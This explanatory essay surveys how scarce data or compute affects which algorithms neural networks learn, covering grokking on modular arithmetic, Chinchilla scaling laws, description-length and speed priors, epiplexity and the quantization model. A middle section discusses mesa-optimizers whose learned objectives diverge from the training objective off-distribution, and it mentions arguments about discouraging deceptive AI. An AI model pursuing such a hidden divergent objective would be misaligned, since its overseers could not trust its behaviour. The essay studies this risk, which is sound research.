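# How Data Scarcity and Compute Scarcity Shape What Neural Networks Learn

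## Data, compute and the kinds of algorithm a network can learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers on a set of examples. The trained network does the task using an algorithm that no programmer chose. That algorithm depends on the examples and on the amount of computation used in training, either of which can be scarce. Researchers know a good deal about how a shortage of data or computation affects a network's accuracy, but less about how it affects the kind of algorithm the network learns. The kind of algorithm matters for safety because two networks with identical training scores can behave differently when conditions change.

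### Four ways to fit the same examples

Addition modulo 113 is a small example of the problem. The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and subtract 113 if the sum reaches 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on 30 percent of the pairs, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. At least four kinds of program would get every training pair right.

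A *memorizing solution* stores the 3,830 answers and does not help with the other 8,939 pairs. The network had more than enough weights to store those answers, since one layer alone has 2 × 128 × 512 = 131,072.

A *heuristic solution* is a collection of fast partial rules. For addition modulo 113, one such collection gives the plain sum if both numbers are 56 or less, subtracts 113 from the sum if both are 57 or more, and, for mixed pairs, subtracts 113 only if the larger number is at least 85. The first two rules are always right but the third often fails, so together they give the correct answer on 11,145 of the 12,769 pairs, or 87 percent. Adding a short list of the exceptions that appear in the training data makes the training score perfect.

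A *general rule* gets every pair right, including pairs that weren't in the training data. The schoolbook rule is to add the two numbers, then subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more. The networks that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used a less familiar but equivalent rule. They turned each number into an angle, added the angles using trigonometric identities, and read the answer off the resulting rotation.

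*Search* finds the same answers by testing each candidate c from 0 to 112 and outputting the one for which a + b − c is a multiple of 113. This can take 113 checks, while the schoolbook rule needs one addition and one comparison.

On unseen pairs, the table fails, the patchwork fails about one time in eight, and the rule and the search are always right. The rule and the search give the same answers on all 12,769 pairs but can differ on larger numbers. For 200 and 300, a rule that subtracts 113 once returns 387, while the search returns the correct answer, 48. Real networks also combine these types of algorithm. For part of their training, the networks in this experiment held both memorized answers and the general mechanism.

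### Measuring data and compute

Most measurements of the effects of scarcity come from language models, which predict text one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The *loss* is the average penalty for wrong predictions, measured on text outside the training set unless stated otherwise. A loss of 2.0 means the model gave the actual next token a geometric average probability of about 13.5 percent. Giving every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary the same probability would result in a loss of 10.4. An *epoch* is one full pass through the training data.

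Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, a total called the training compute, C. For each token, making the prediction requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out the corrections requires about four more operations per parameter. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared this approximation with a detailed count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found that the ratio of the two ranged from 0.99 to 1.10.

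Their main result is the starting point for most later work on the subject. From over 400 training runs they fitted a formula for the loss, known as the Chinchilla formula after the model they built to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the cost of a model that is too small, and B/D^β the cost of too little data. The published constants turned out to be off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a figure and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

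L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies it to two DeepMind models, Chinchilla and the older, larger Gopher, and to a hypothetical model with a billion parameters.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss | Saved by doubling parameters | Saved by doubling tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 | 0.011 | 0.030 |
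| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Invented small model | 1 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.357 | 0.075 | 2.250 | 0.077 | 0.017 |

Doubling either the parameters or the training tokens doubles the compute. For Gopher, spending extra compute on tokens would have reduced the loss almost three times as much as spending it on parameters. For Chinchilla, which had 20 tokens per parameter, the two would have reduced it about equally. The prediction held up when Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

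Gopher could have trained on more text, since Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens came from the same collection. It was undertrained, not short of data, because its budget had gone into size. But suppose that 300 billion tokens had been all the text in existence, and that training used each token once. By the formula, even an infinitely large model would then have stopped at a loss of 1.949. More compute could have lowered Gopher's loss by at most 0.050, and fresh text by up to 0.132. This is *data scarcity*, the regime in which more or fresher training data would improve a model more than further computation would. In *compute scarcity*, text is plentiful and computation is the limit, as it would be for the billion-parameter model if its developer could not afford a larger one.

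The formula blurs this distinction because D does two jobs. It counts the tokens that training processes, and it also stands for the supply of text, on what Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, point out is an assumption that every token is new. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separate the two jobs. They write D for unique examples only and T for all examples processed, repeats included, and propose

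L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

where L₀ is the loss of blind guessing. The three parts of h stand for a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting, which grows as the model gets larger and the distinct examples get fewer. In the 2022 formula a larger model always helps; here it can hurt. Across 18 tests of extrapolation to larger budgets or larger data sets, this version had the lowest median error in 16.

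None of these constants is very reliable to the third decimal. All three rows of the table lie outside the range of the original runs, which went up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of runs, including the reconstruction used here, and looked for alternative fits at least as good as the standard one. When they extended these fits to 300 times the largest training budget, the estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is more reliable within the original data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it barely changes under three different ways of counting parameters.

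### Three ways to be short of compute

Compute scarcity can mean too little training, too small a model, or too few steps per input, and these may favor different algorithms.

The first case is too little training. In the modular addition experiment, the network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on unseen pairs until about 10,000 epochs had passed. Stopping at 5,000 would have left a network that had mostly memorized the training pairs. The extra epochs contained no new pairs, so the network moved from memorized answers to a general rule through more computation alone.

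Too small a model can have the opposite effect, because a network without room for 3,830 separate answers can fit them only with something more compact. A very small network, though, may have no room for the general rule either. Developers often deliberately train models that are small for the amount of data. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on a reported 15 trillion tokens, which *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) puts at over ten times the Chinchilla amount. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had fewer than two tokens per parameter. Chinchilla's 20-to-1 ratio of tokens to parameters minimizes only the training loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, and a smaller model costs less every time someone runs it.

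*Too few steps per input* is a shortage that occurs when the network computes an answer. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and training does not add more. A table needs only one lookup, while a search that runs its checks one after another needs up to 113 steps, so a tight limit on steps favors stored answers and quick heuristics. The formula C = 6ND does not account for this limit, since a wide, shallow network and a narrow, deep one can have the same N and D yet differ severalfold in how many operations they can perform in sequence. A model that writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer gets more steps from the same weights.

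Whether scarce compute favors memorizing therefore depends on whether it limits training time or network size. Stopping the addition run early would favor memorizing, but shrinking the network far enough would make memorizing impossible.

### Many examples or many tasks

Data scarcity should similarly be divided into a shortage of examples and a shortage of *task diversity*, the number of distinct tasks or environments in the training data. Twelve thousand sums modulo 113 are all examples of one task, while a hundred sums for each of 120 moduli give the same number of examples spread over 120 tasks. A network could fit the second set with 120 separate routines, but those would fail on a new modulus. A single routine that takes the modulus as an input would still work.

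In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) varied something similar to task diversity while holding the length of training fixed. They made up 100 "facts", each a pair of tokens in which the first should call up the second, and embedded them in ten templates of background tokens. Each fact appeared in one to nine of the templates. At every level of diversity, their small transformers became perfect on the combinations of fact and template they had trained on. But when each fact had appeared in very few templates, recall on new combinations could fail in some versions of the setup, however long training went on. High diversity slowed learning, so an intermediate level did best when training was short.

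The low-diversity networks had enough capacity for a general solution, but they had not learned one in training. When the researchers transplanted the layers that encode and decode tokens from a network trained on diverse data, the remaining layers could learn a general solution from the low-diversity data. The networks were tiny and the data artificial, but the results show how a lack of variety can still limit what a network learns when examples and training time are plentiful, and why the best level of variety depends on the compute available.

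### Search, look-ahead and mesa-optimizers

Search means computing an answer by generating several candidates and comparing them against a criterion. *Look-ahead* is a weaker condition. A chess network looks ahead if it represents the move it will probably make two turns from now and uses that to choose its present move, even if it considers only one line of play. It searches if it works out several lines and picks the best.

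Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term *mesa-optimizer*, which links search to AI safety, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is itself an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights. When training produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa", from a Greek word for below, is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective it uses is its mesa-objective. They were concerned that the mesa-objective might match the training objective on the training examples but differ from it on other inputs.

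Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal mechanism. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only the person who designed it was optimizing for anything. Likewise, a lookup table is never a mesa-optimizer, however well it performs. The definition is also broader than the worry behind it, because it would include a network that tried all 113 candidates against a divisibility test, even though that network's objective is harmless.

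The trigonometric network from the addition experiment is a borderline case between an optimizer and a general rule. It scores every candidate answer c with a sum of terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), where each w is a fixed frequency, and picks the candidate with the highest score, which is the correct answer. But the network adds a and b before it scores any candidate, and then computes all the scores at once with a single fixed multiplication. Any image classifier also scores each possible label, and Hubinger and colleagues say that such classifiers are not in general optimizers. "General rule" therefore seems the better label. But the choice of label can depend heavily on how one describes the network, and the 2019 paper acknowledges that no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists.

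### Why a low loss does not reveal the algorithm

The loss depends only on a network's outputs, so two algorithms with the same outputs on the test data have the same loss. Held-out examples can reveal that a network has only memorized a table of answers. They are less useful for distinguishing algorithms that work across the whole range of the test, as both the rule and the search do for modular addition.

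Evan Hubinger, first author on the 2019 paper, described this as a problem of unidentifiability in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. His example is a network trained to solve small mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit, so going to the exit and going to the arrow are the same behavior. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle, the network may competently navigate to the wrong one. Skilled play also doesn't reveal which kind of algorithm a network has learned. Hubinger guessed that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, ran mostly on heuristics, although its play was plainly aimed at winning.

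Two networks can give the right answer on every possible input and still compute it in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found that small changes in the setup led to different algorithms from the same training set. Networks with ordinary attention (the component that lets a transformer combine information from different positions) tended to add angles, like the hands of a clock. Networks with fixed attention instead averaged two points on a circle and worked out which "pizza slice" the average fell in. How much these algorithms really differ is open to argument, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents both as versions of one more abstract procedure. It is still an open question which of the algorithms that fit the data training will produce,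 and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this among the problems he wants mathematicians to work on.

To find out which algorithm a network has learned, researchers have to test it on inputs where the candidate algorithms give different outputs, or examine its internal computations. Nanda and colleagues took the second approach. Deleting the handful of frequencies they had concluded the network relied on reduced its performance to chance, while deleting the other 95 percent improved it slightly.

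## What theory predicts about each kind of scarcity

Several kinds of program can fit the same modular sums, so a theory of learning needs a way to rank them. The oldest way is by length. Occam's razor is the principle that the simplest explanation of the facts is preferable, and information theory makes it exact by measuring length in bits. This measure gives definite predictions about what networks learn when data is scarce. To predict what they learn when computation is scarce, a theory must also count running time.

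### Counting the bits of a table and a rule

Imagine a sender who has to transmit the answers to n sums modulo 113 to a receiver who already has the sums. The sender can transmit a program, followed by whatever the receiver needs to correct or complete the program's output. The *two-part description length* is the total:

description length = |P| + log₂ 1/P(x)

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits and P(x) is the probability the program gives to the actual data x. If the program gives the data a probability of 1, the total is just |P|. Under the minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen developed, the best program is the one with the smallest total.

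Storing an answer between 0 and 112 takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, so a table of n answers takes about 6.8n bits. Suppose that a general rule takes 2,000 bits (an invented figure) however many sums there are. The table is then shorter for up to 293 examples, after which the rule is shorter. With 100 examples, the table takes only about 682 bits, far fewer than the rule, which is why scarce data favor memorizing.

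Heuristics fall in between. Suppose the patchwork of partial rules takes 500 bits to describe and is right on 87 percent of pairs. The sender must also flag the pairs the rules get wrong and supply their answers, which takes about 1.4 bits per pair, averaged over all pairs.

| Examples | Table of answers | Heuristics plus exceptions | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 340 bits | 570 bits | 2,000 bits |
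| 500 | 3,410 bits | 1,210 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 3,830 | 26,120 bits | 5,920 bits | 2,000 bits |

The heuristics become more economical than the table at about 93 examples, and the rule becomes more economical than the heuristics at about 1,060. Nanda and colleagues trained on 3,830 pairs, which by these estimates is well above the point where the rule becomes the most economical of the three.

The crossover points depend heavily on the language of the programs. In Python the rule takes nine characters, (a+b)%113, or 72 bits. It would be shorter than the table after 11 examples, and the heuristics, which take longer to write down, would never be shortest. A neural network has no built-in remainder operation and has to construct one from multiplications and additions, and nobody knows exactly how many bits that takes. Theorists tend not to worry about this because any universal computer can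 emulate any other, so, as *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes, the choice of machine makes no difference "up to a constant". The constant matters little when the data run to billions of bits. With a few hundred examples, a constant of 2,000 bits decides which description is shortest, so the theory's predictions are least definite when data are scarcest.

### Adding the cost of running time

This count does not penalize slow programs. Suppose a 1,500-bit program, 500 bits shorter than the rule, searches through all 113 candidate answers. Without a time limit, the search always beats the rule, and it beats the heuristics from about 710 examples. A limit of 50 steps per answer rules out the search, so the heuristics have the lowest count until the rule overtakes them at 1,060 examples. With 800 examples, imposing this limit therefore changes the program with the lowest count from the search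 to the heuristics.

Instead of a hard limit, one can make slow programs gradually less probable. A *prior* is the probability that each explanation has before any data come in. Ray Solomonoff proposed the standard *simplicity prior* in 1964. It feeds a universal computer a program made of coin tosses and asks how likely the output is to begin with the string x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

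Solomonoff's universal prior, M, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, regardless of running time. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) reports that a predictor that uses M soon stops making errors if some program generates the data without randomness. But no computer can calculate M exactly.

The *speed prior* also makes running time costly. It grew out of a search method that Leonid Levin published in 1973, which runs all possible programs but gives the short ones more time. The search goes through numbered phases, and phase i runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. A 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps and a 15-bit program that needs 30 both finish in phase 20. In general a program finishes once i reaches |p| + log₂ t, where t is its running time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, turned this sum directly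 into a prior:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)/t, summed over the same programs

Here doubling the running time costs exactly as much as one more bit of length.

Schmidhuber's original speed prior, introduced in *The Speed Prior* (2002), penalizes slow programs less than the 2016 version does. Schmidhuber reasoned that the machine that produced the data probably had limited resources too. He therefore required that the strings no program can compute within time t have a total probability at most proportional to 1/t. Filan and colleagues show that the resulting prior is roughly Σ 2^(−2|p|)/t. Program length counts twice, so doubling the running time reduces a program's weight only as much as adding half a bit to its length. Of the two programs that finish in phase 20, the shorter, slower one gets about 31 times the weight of the other, whereas the 2016 version gives them nearly equal weights.

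Both versions of the speed prior penalize slow programs only mildly. The modular search is at most about 113 times slower than the rule, a penalty of at most about 6.8 bits under the 2016 prior, and it is 500 bits shorter. The search is therefore still more probable than the rule under the speed prior, although the cap of 50 steps excluded it.

The same arithmetic applies to search in general. Suppose one program stores k bits of a solution and another finds them by trying all 2^k possibilities. The second program is k bits shorter but about 2^k times slower. Under the 2016 prior, these effects cancel, apart from the bits needed for the search procedure itself. Schmidhuber's prior favors the second program by a factor of 2^k, and any search more efficient than brute force does better under both priors. A preference for speed therefore does not automatically favor heuristics over search, which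 matters for later arguments that such a preference would discourage deceptive AI systems. Favoring heuristics would require a steeper penalty on running time or a hard limit, such as the fixed number of layers in a transformer.

These priors also require far too much computation to use as training methods. Filan and colleagues proved that predictions from their prior are wrong only about log n times in n symbols if a reasonably fast program generates the sequence. But they showed that no algorithm computes the prior in polynomial time, the usual standard for feasible computation.

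### How much structure a limited learner can extract

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, combine description length with a hard time limit. They treat the whole data set X as a random draw and consider only programs that can, within T steps, both generate such data sets and calculate the probability of any given one. Among these, P* is the program that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

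where E is the average over possible draws of the data. They then split the minimum into two parts. The *epiplexity* S_T(X) is the length of P*, and the *time-bounded entropy* H_T(X) is the other term, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]. Epiplexity is the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to that observer.

A string of fair coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program that gives heads and tails equal probability predicts it as well as any other program. The pattern 010101… has almost no entropy or epiplexity. A cryptographic random number generator expands a short seed into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses. That string is nearly all entropy to an observer with limited time, but an observer with unlimited time could recover the seed.

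With the invented figures for modular addition, the 50-step limit, and the sums themselves given, a data set of 50 sums has near-zero epiplexity and 340 bits of entropy. With 500 sums, there are 500 bits of epiplexity, which describe the heuristics, and about 710 bits of entropy. With 3,830 sums, there are 2,000 bits of epiplexity and zero entropy. Memorized answers add nothing to epiplexity here because a table of answers for one random sample of 50 sums barely helps with another.

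A chess experiment in the same paper suggests that epiplexity is a useful measure. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on online games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which a model can work out by following the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer the moves that led to it. The second format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, models trained on either format did equally well on chess puzzles, but those that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. At small compute budgets the gap in epiplexity disappeared. The researchers think this is probably because the models had learned only surface statistics common to both formats. Two data sets can therefore look equally rich when compute is scarce, even if a model with more compute would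 learn more from one of them.

To estimate epiplexity for large data sets, Finzi and colleagues needed the description length of a trained network. Listing the weights would be wasteful. In the modular addition network, the 131,072 weights of one layer would take 4.2 million bits at 32 bits each, while the answers to all 12,769 sums take 87,000. They describe the training process instead. If a sender and receiver run the same training code, the sender can encode each new piece of data with the network's current predictions, using a number of bits equal to the current loss, and both then train on it. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the same data with the final network gives an estimate of how much the network has absorbed. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level.

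The formula for the ample-compute case follows from a Chinchilla-type loss law. With unlimited compute the model can be arbitrarily large, so the term for model size vanishes and the loss after D training tokens is E + (D₀/D)^β. (In the earlier notation, D₀^β is B.) The area above the final loss is then approximately

|P| = β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

Let D_X be the number of tokens in the data set to be encoded. Each further training token lengthens the model's description by β(D₀/D)^β. It also improves the predictions, which shortens the encoded data by D_X/D times that amount. The gain exceeds the cost until D reaches D_X, so the best amount of training data equals the size of the data set, and the epiplexity levels off at

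S_∞(X) = β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D_X^(1−β)

More data raises this ceiling, but more compute does not. With the corrected Chinchilla constants and 300 billion tokens, the ceiling is about 33 billion bits (4 gigabytes), or roughly 4 percent of the total description length. Ten times as much text would raise it by a factor of 4.3. When compute is the limit instead, Finzi and colleagues find that epiplexity grows as about T^0.19, so ten times the compute yields only about 1.5 times as much structure.

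The absolute figures are rough, because this way of coding typically gives estimates several times larger than a more rigorous method in the same paper. The derivation also assumes smooth loss curves, and more compute can sometimes reduce epiplexity. It did so when a network predicting cellular automata (grids that evolve by simple rules) apparently switched to a short program that simulated them step by step. The formula doesn't distinguish kinds of structure either, so those 33 billion bits could be facts about the world, heuristics or general rules.

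### Which skills go missing

The *quantization model* describes what a network leaves out when resources run short. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that prediction depends on many separate skills, or "quanta", each of which a network either has or lacks. A quantum may be a fact or an algorithm. They also assume that networks learn the most frequently useful skills first, and that the share of examples needing the k-th most common skill follows a power law:

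p_k = k^(−(α+1))/ζ(α+1)

where α is positive and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version each example needs exactly one skill. If learning a skill lowers the loss on its examples from b to a, then a network with the first n skills has an average loss of

L = a + (b − a) · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + constant · n^(−α)

The loss falls smoothly as n grows, even though the network learns each skill abruptly. The effect of a data or compute shortage then depends on how it limits n.

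If every skill takes C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for N/C skills, so the excess loss falls as N^(−α). For data, Michaud and colleagues assume a network needs at least τ examples of a skill to learn it. A data set of D examples contains about D·p_k examples of skill k, so the last skill learned is skill n, where D·p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^(−(α+1)), n grows as (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)).

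The argument for training time is similar. A rare skill contributes little to the average correction at each training step, so the number of steps needed to learn it should be proportional to 1/p_k. If the most common skill takes S₁ steps, the n-th most common takes S₁·n^(α+1).

| Shortage | Number of skills learned grows as | Excess loss falls as | Increase needed to double the skills if α = 1 |
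|---|---|---|---|
| Too few parameters, N | N/C | N^(−α) | 2 times |
| Too few examples, D | (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)) | D^(−α/(α+1)) | 4 times |
| Too few training steps, S | (S/S₁)^(1/(α+1)) | S^(−α/(α+1)) | 4 times |

All three shortages keep a network from learning the rarest skills, but the remedies differ. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the model to repeated text and points out that further passes over the same corpus add no new rare skills. Extra epochs can therefore make up for too little training but not for too few examples. Enlarging the network also helps less when the data set is small, because the data lacks the skills that the extra capacity could be used to learn.

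Michaud and colleagues take the threshold τ as given, noting that experiments on arithmetic had found similar thresholds. Such a threshold might come from description length. A 2,000-bit rule that saves 6.8 bits each time it applies makes up for its own length after 294 uses. Suppose the skills are additions with different moduli, all with these same bit counts, and that α = 1. In a data set of a million sums, only the 45 most common moduli occur 294 times or more. The others make up 1.3 percent of the examples, and for them a table takes fewer bits than a rule. With four million sums, 90 moduli pass the threshold. On this account, a network trained on scarce data would learn general rules for common tasks and store answers for rare ones, and with more data it would learn rules for more of the tasks.

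The example also exposes a weakness in the quantization model, which treats skills as independent. A single routine that takes the modulus as an input would handle every modulus. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a hierarchy, in which some skills depend on others, might be more realistic. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) follows this direction, listing "domino" accounts, in which progress on one skill depends on progress on another, and a case where broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. If skills share parts, a rare one may need far fewer examples than its own frequency suggests.

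Michaud and colleagues tested the model on artificial data with 500 subtasks. Each input contained 100 random bits and a label for the subtask, and the network had to predict whether the three bits assigned to that subtask contained an odd or even number of ones. Subtask frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4. Small networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The exponents fit less well. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45 because the rare subtasks took less extra time than expected.

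Language models give weaker support. Across the first six Pythia models, loss fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083, so skill frequencies should fall with rank at a slope of −1.083. To check this, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly they would change the smallest model's weights. Some groups made sense as skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, which agrees with the prediction only because the method's uncertainty is at least 0.2. Predictions of most tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of one. Either most tokens depend on many skills or learning is not really discrete, and the researchers say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

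The corrected Chinchilla fit is also evidence against the quantization model's predicted exponents. If the parameter exponent is α, the model predicts a data exponent of α/(α+1), which is always smaller. Michaud and colleagues noted in 2023 that the original Chinchilla exponents, about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, were slightly closer to this prediction than to equality. The corrected fit gives 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, while the model would predict 0.258 for data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the model predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. For Pythia, the model overestimates the step exponent, predicting 0.077 when the measured values are 0.037 to 0.06. The evidence supports the predicted order of learning, with common skills learned before rare ones, better than it supports the predicted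 rates.

### Gradient descent does not count bits

The main objection to explaining learning by description length is that networks do not learn by minimizing it. Gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting the weights, does not compare whole programs, and the loss has no term for program length.

Description length does not predict how long the modular addition network took to learn the rule. Using the invented bit counts, the rule is 24,000 bits shorter than the table for the network's 3,830 examples, yet the network memorized first and learned the rule only thousands of epochs later. Developers also cannot easily use description length as the training objective. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), the two ways of estimating epiplexity do not naturally give the signal gradient descent would need, one that takes little compute and is updated with each batch of examples.

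Training limits a network's description length even when the training objective does not penalize it. Anyone with the training code, the random seed and the 3,830 answers could rebuild the modular addition network exactly, so its weights contain at most about 26,000 bits of information beyond the code and the seed, however many weights there are. This limit tightens as data become scarcer. But a table of the answers also takes about 26,000 bits, so the limit does not explain why a network would go on to find a 2,000-bit rule.

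Finzi and colleagues also propose replacing the set of all programs with the set that a given architecture and training method can reach. They already do something similar in their measurements, where they use trained networks and count training computation toward the time limit T. They expect the resulting errors to be too small to change the ranking of data sets that differ clearly. This ties epiplexity to real networks, but it then measures only how much structure training has found and doesn't predict which of two reachable algorithms training will produce.

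The objection does not apply to the quantization model's account of training time, which depends only on how strongly frequent and rare skills influence each step of gradient descent. The prediction that scarcity removes rare skills first could therefore hold even if length has no effect on gradient descent. It is harder to defend the claim that networks learn a rule rather than a table that fits the training data equally well. The training loss does not favor either one, so something else in training has to favor compact solutions. One candidate is *weight decay*, a common addition to training that continually shrinks the weights, so that a network keeps only the large weights that its accuracy depends on.

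## Arithmetic experiments: memorizing the answers or learning the rule

Weight decay gives a general rule an advantage only if the rule needs smaller weights than a table of answers. Small arithmetic tasks are good for checking this because researchers can list every possible question, hold some back for testing, and sometimes work out exactly how the trained network gets its answers.

### Generalization long after memorization

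In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so they had to infer from the examples how the numbers were related. In one run, a network trained on half the table reached nearly perfect accuracy on that half within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely rose above chance until about step 100,000, and became nearly perfect only around step 1,000,000. This delayed generalization is known as *grokking*.

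Smaller training sets made the delay longer. For a table of combined reorderings of five objects, with 25 to 30 percent of the table in the training set, removing 1 percent of the data increased the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorized the training set, even with 95 percent of the table and 100,000 steps.

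### How the network adds

In the trigonometric rule that Nanda and colleagues found in their modular addition network, adding 1 to a number turns its angle by w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Their main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each of them, it does the following:

1. The first layer looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the inputs a and b.
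2. The middle layers multiply these values to get the angle of the sum: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output layer compares this angle with that of every candidate answer c: cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The network outputs the candidate with the highest total over the five frequencies. It never has to subtract 113, because 113 steps always make a whole number of turns. For 100 + 21, 121 has the same angle as 8.

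With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. With equal weights on all five frequencies, the correct answer scores a total of 5 and the wrong one scores about 1.4.

Because they knew the rule, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much the network relied on it at each stage of training. They removed the five frequencies from the network's outputs and checked how much worse it did on the training pairs. Up to epoch 1,400, the network was memorizing and did not use these frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, although its loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. That loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost the memorized answers. The sudden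 improvement therefore came at the end of a gradual change. The total size of the weights fell in both of the later stages, which suggests that weight decay drove these changes.

### Why a table needs larger weights

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned this suggestion into a theory with testable predictions. A *circuit* is an internal mechanism that a network uses to compute its outputs. Training with weight decay minimizes

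loss on the training examples + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and α sets the strength of the decay. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still reduce the first term by scoring the right answers even higher, but this takes larger weights, which increase the second term. Varma and colleagues call a circuit *efficient* if it produces high scores from a small norm. Training should gradually shift weight from less efficient circuits to more efficient ones.

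A memorizing circuit has to store each new example, so its efficiency falls as the training set grows, while a general circuit handles new examples without changing. At some *critical dataset size* the two are equally efficient. This is the same break-even point as in description length, but measured by the size of the weights instead of bits. Grokking also requires the general circuit to be learned more slowly than the memorizing one. When Varma and colleagues simulated two competing circuits that learned at the same speed, the delay before generalization disappeared.

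One test of the premise used networks trained on random answers, which can only be memorized. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed a larger norm to reach the same scores. Networks that used the trigonometric rule needed about the same norm whatever the number of examples. But efficiency varied widely with the random starting weights, so the critical size differs between runs.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

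The theory implies that a network should lose a general rule if its training set shrinks enough. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums modulo 113 until they got every sum right, then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 sums. With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero, which the researchers call *ungrokking*, while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100 percent. With 800 to 1,000 sums, some networks ended at about 70 percent on the other sums. As the theory predicted, the final accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

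Ungrokking is stronger evidence than a failure to generalize from scratch. A network that fails from scratch may never have found the rule, but these networks had already learned it. Training replaced the rule with memorized answers even though it was still right on every remaining example.

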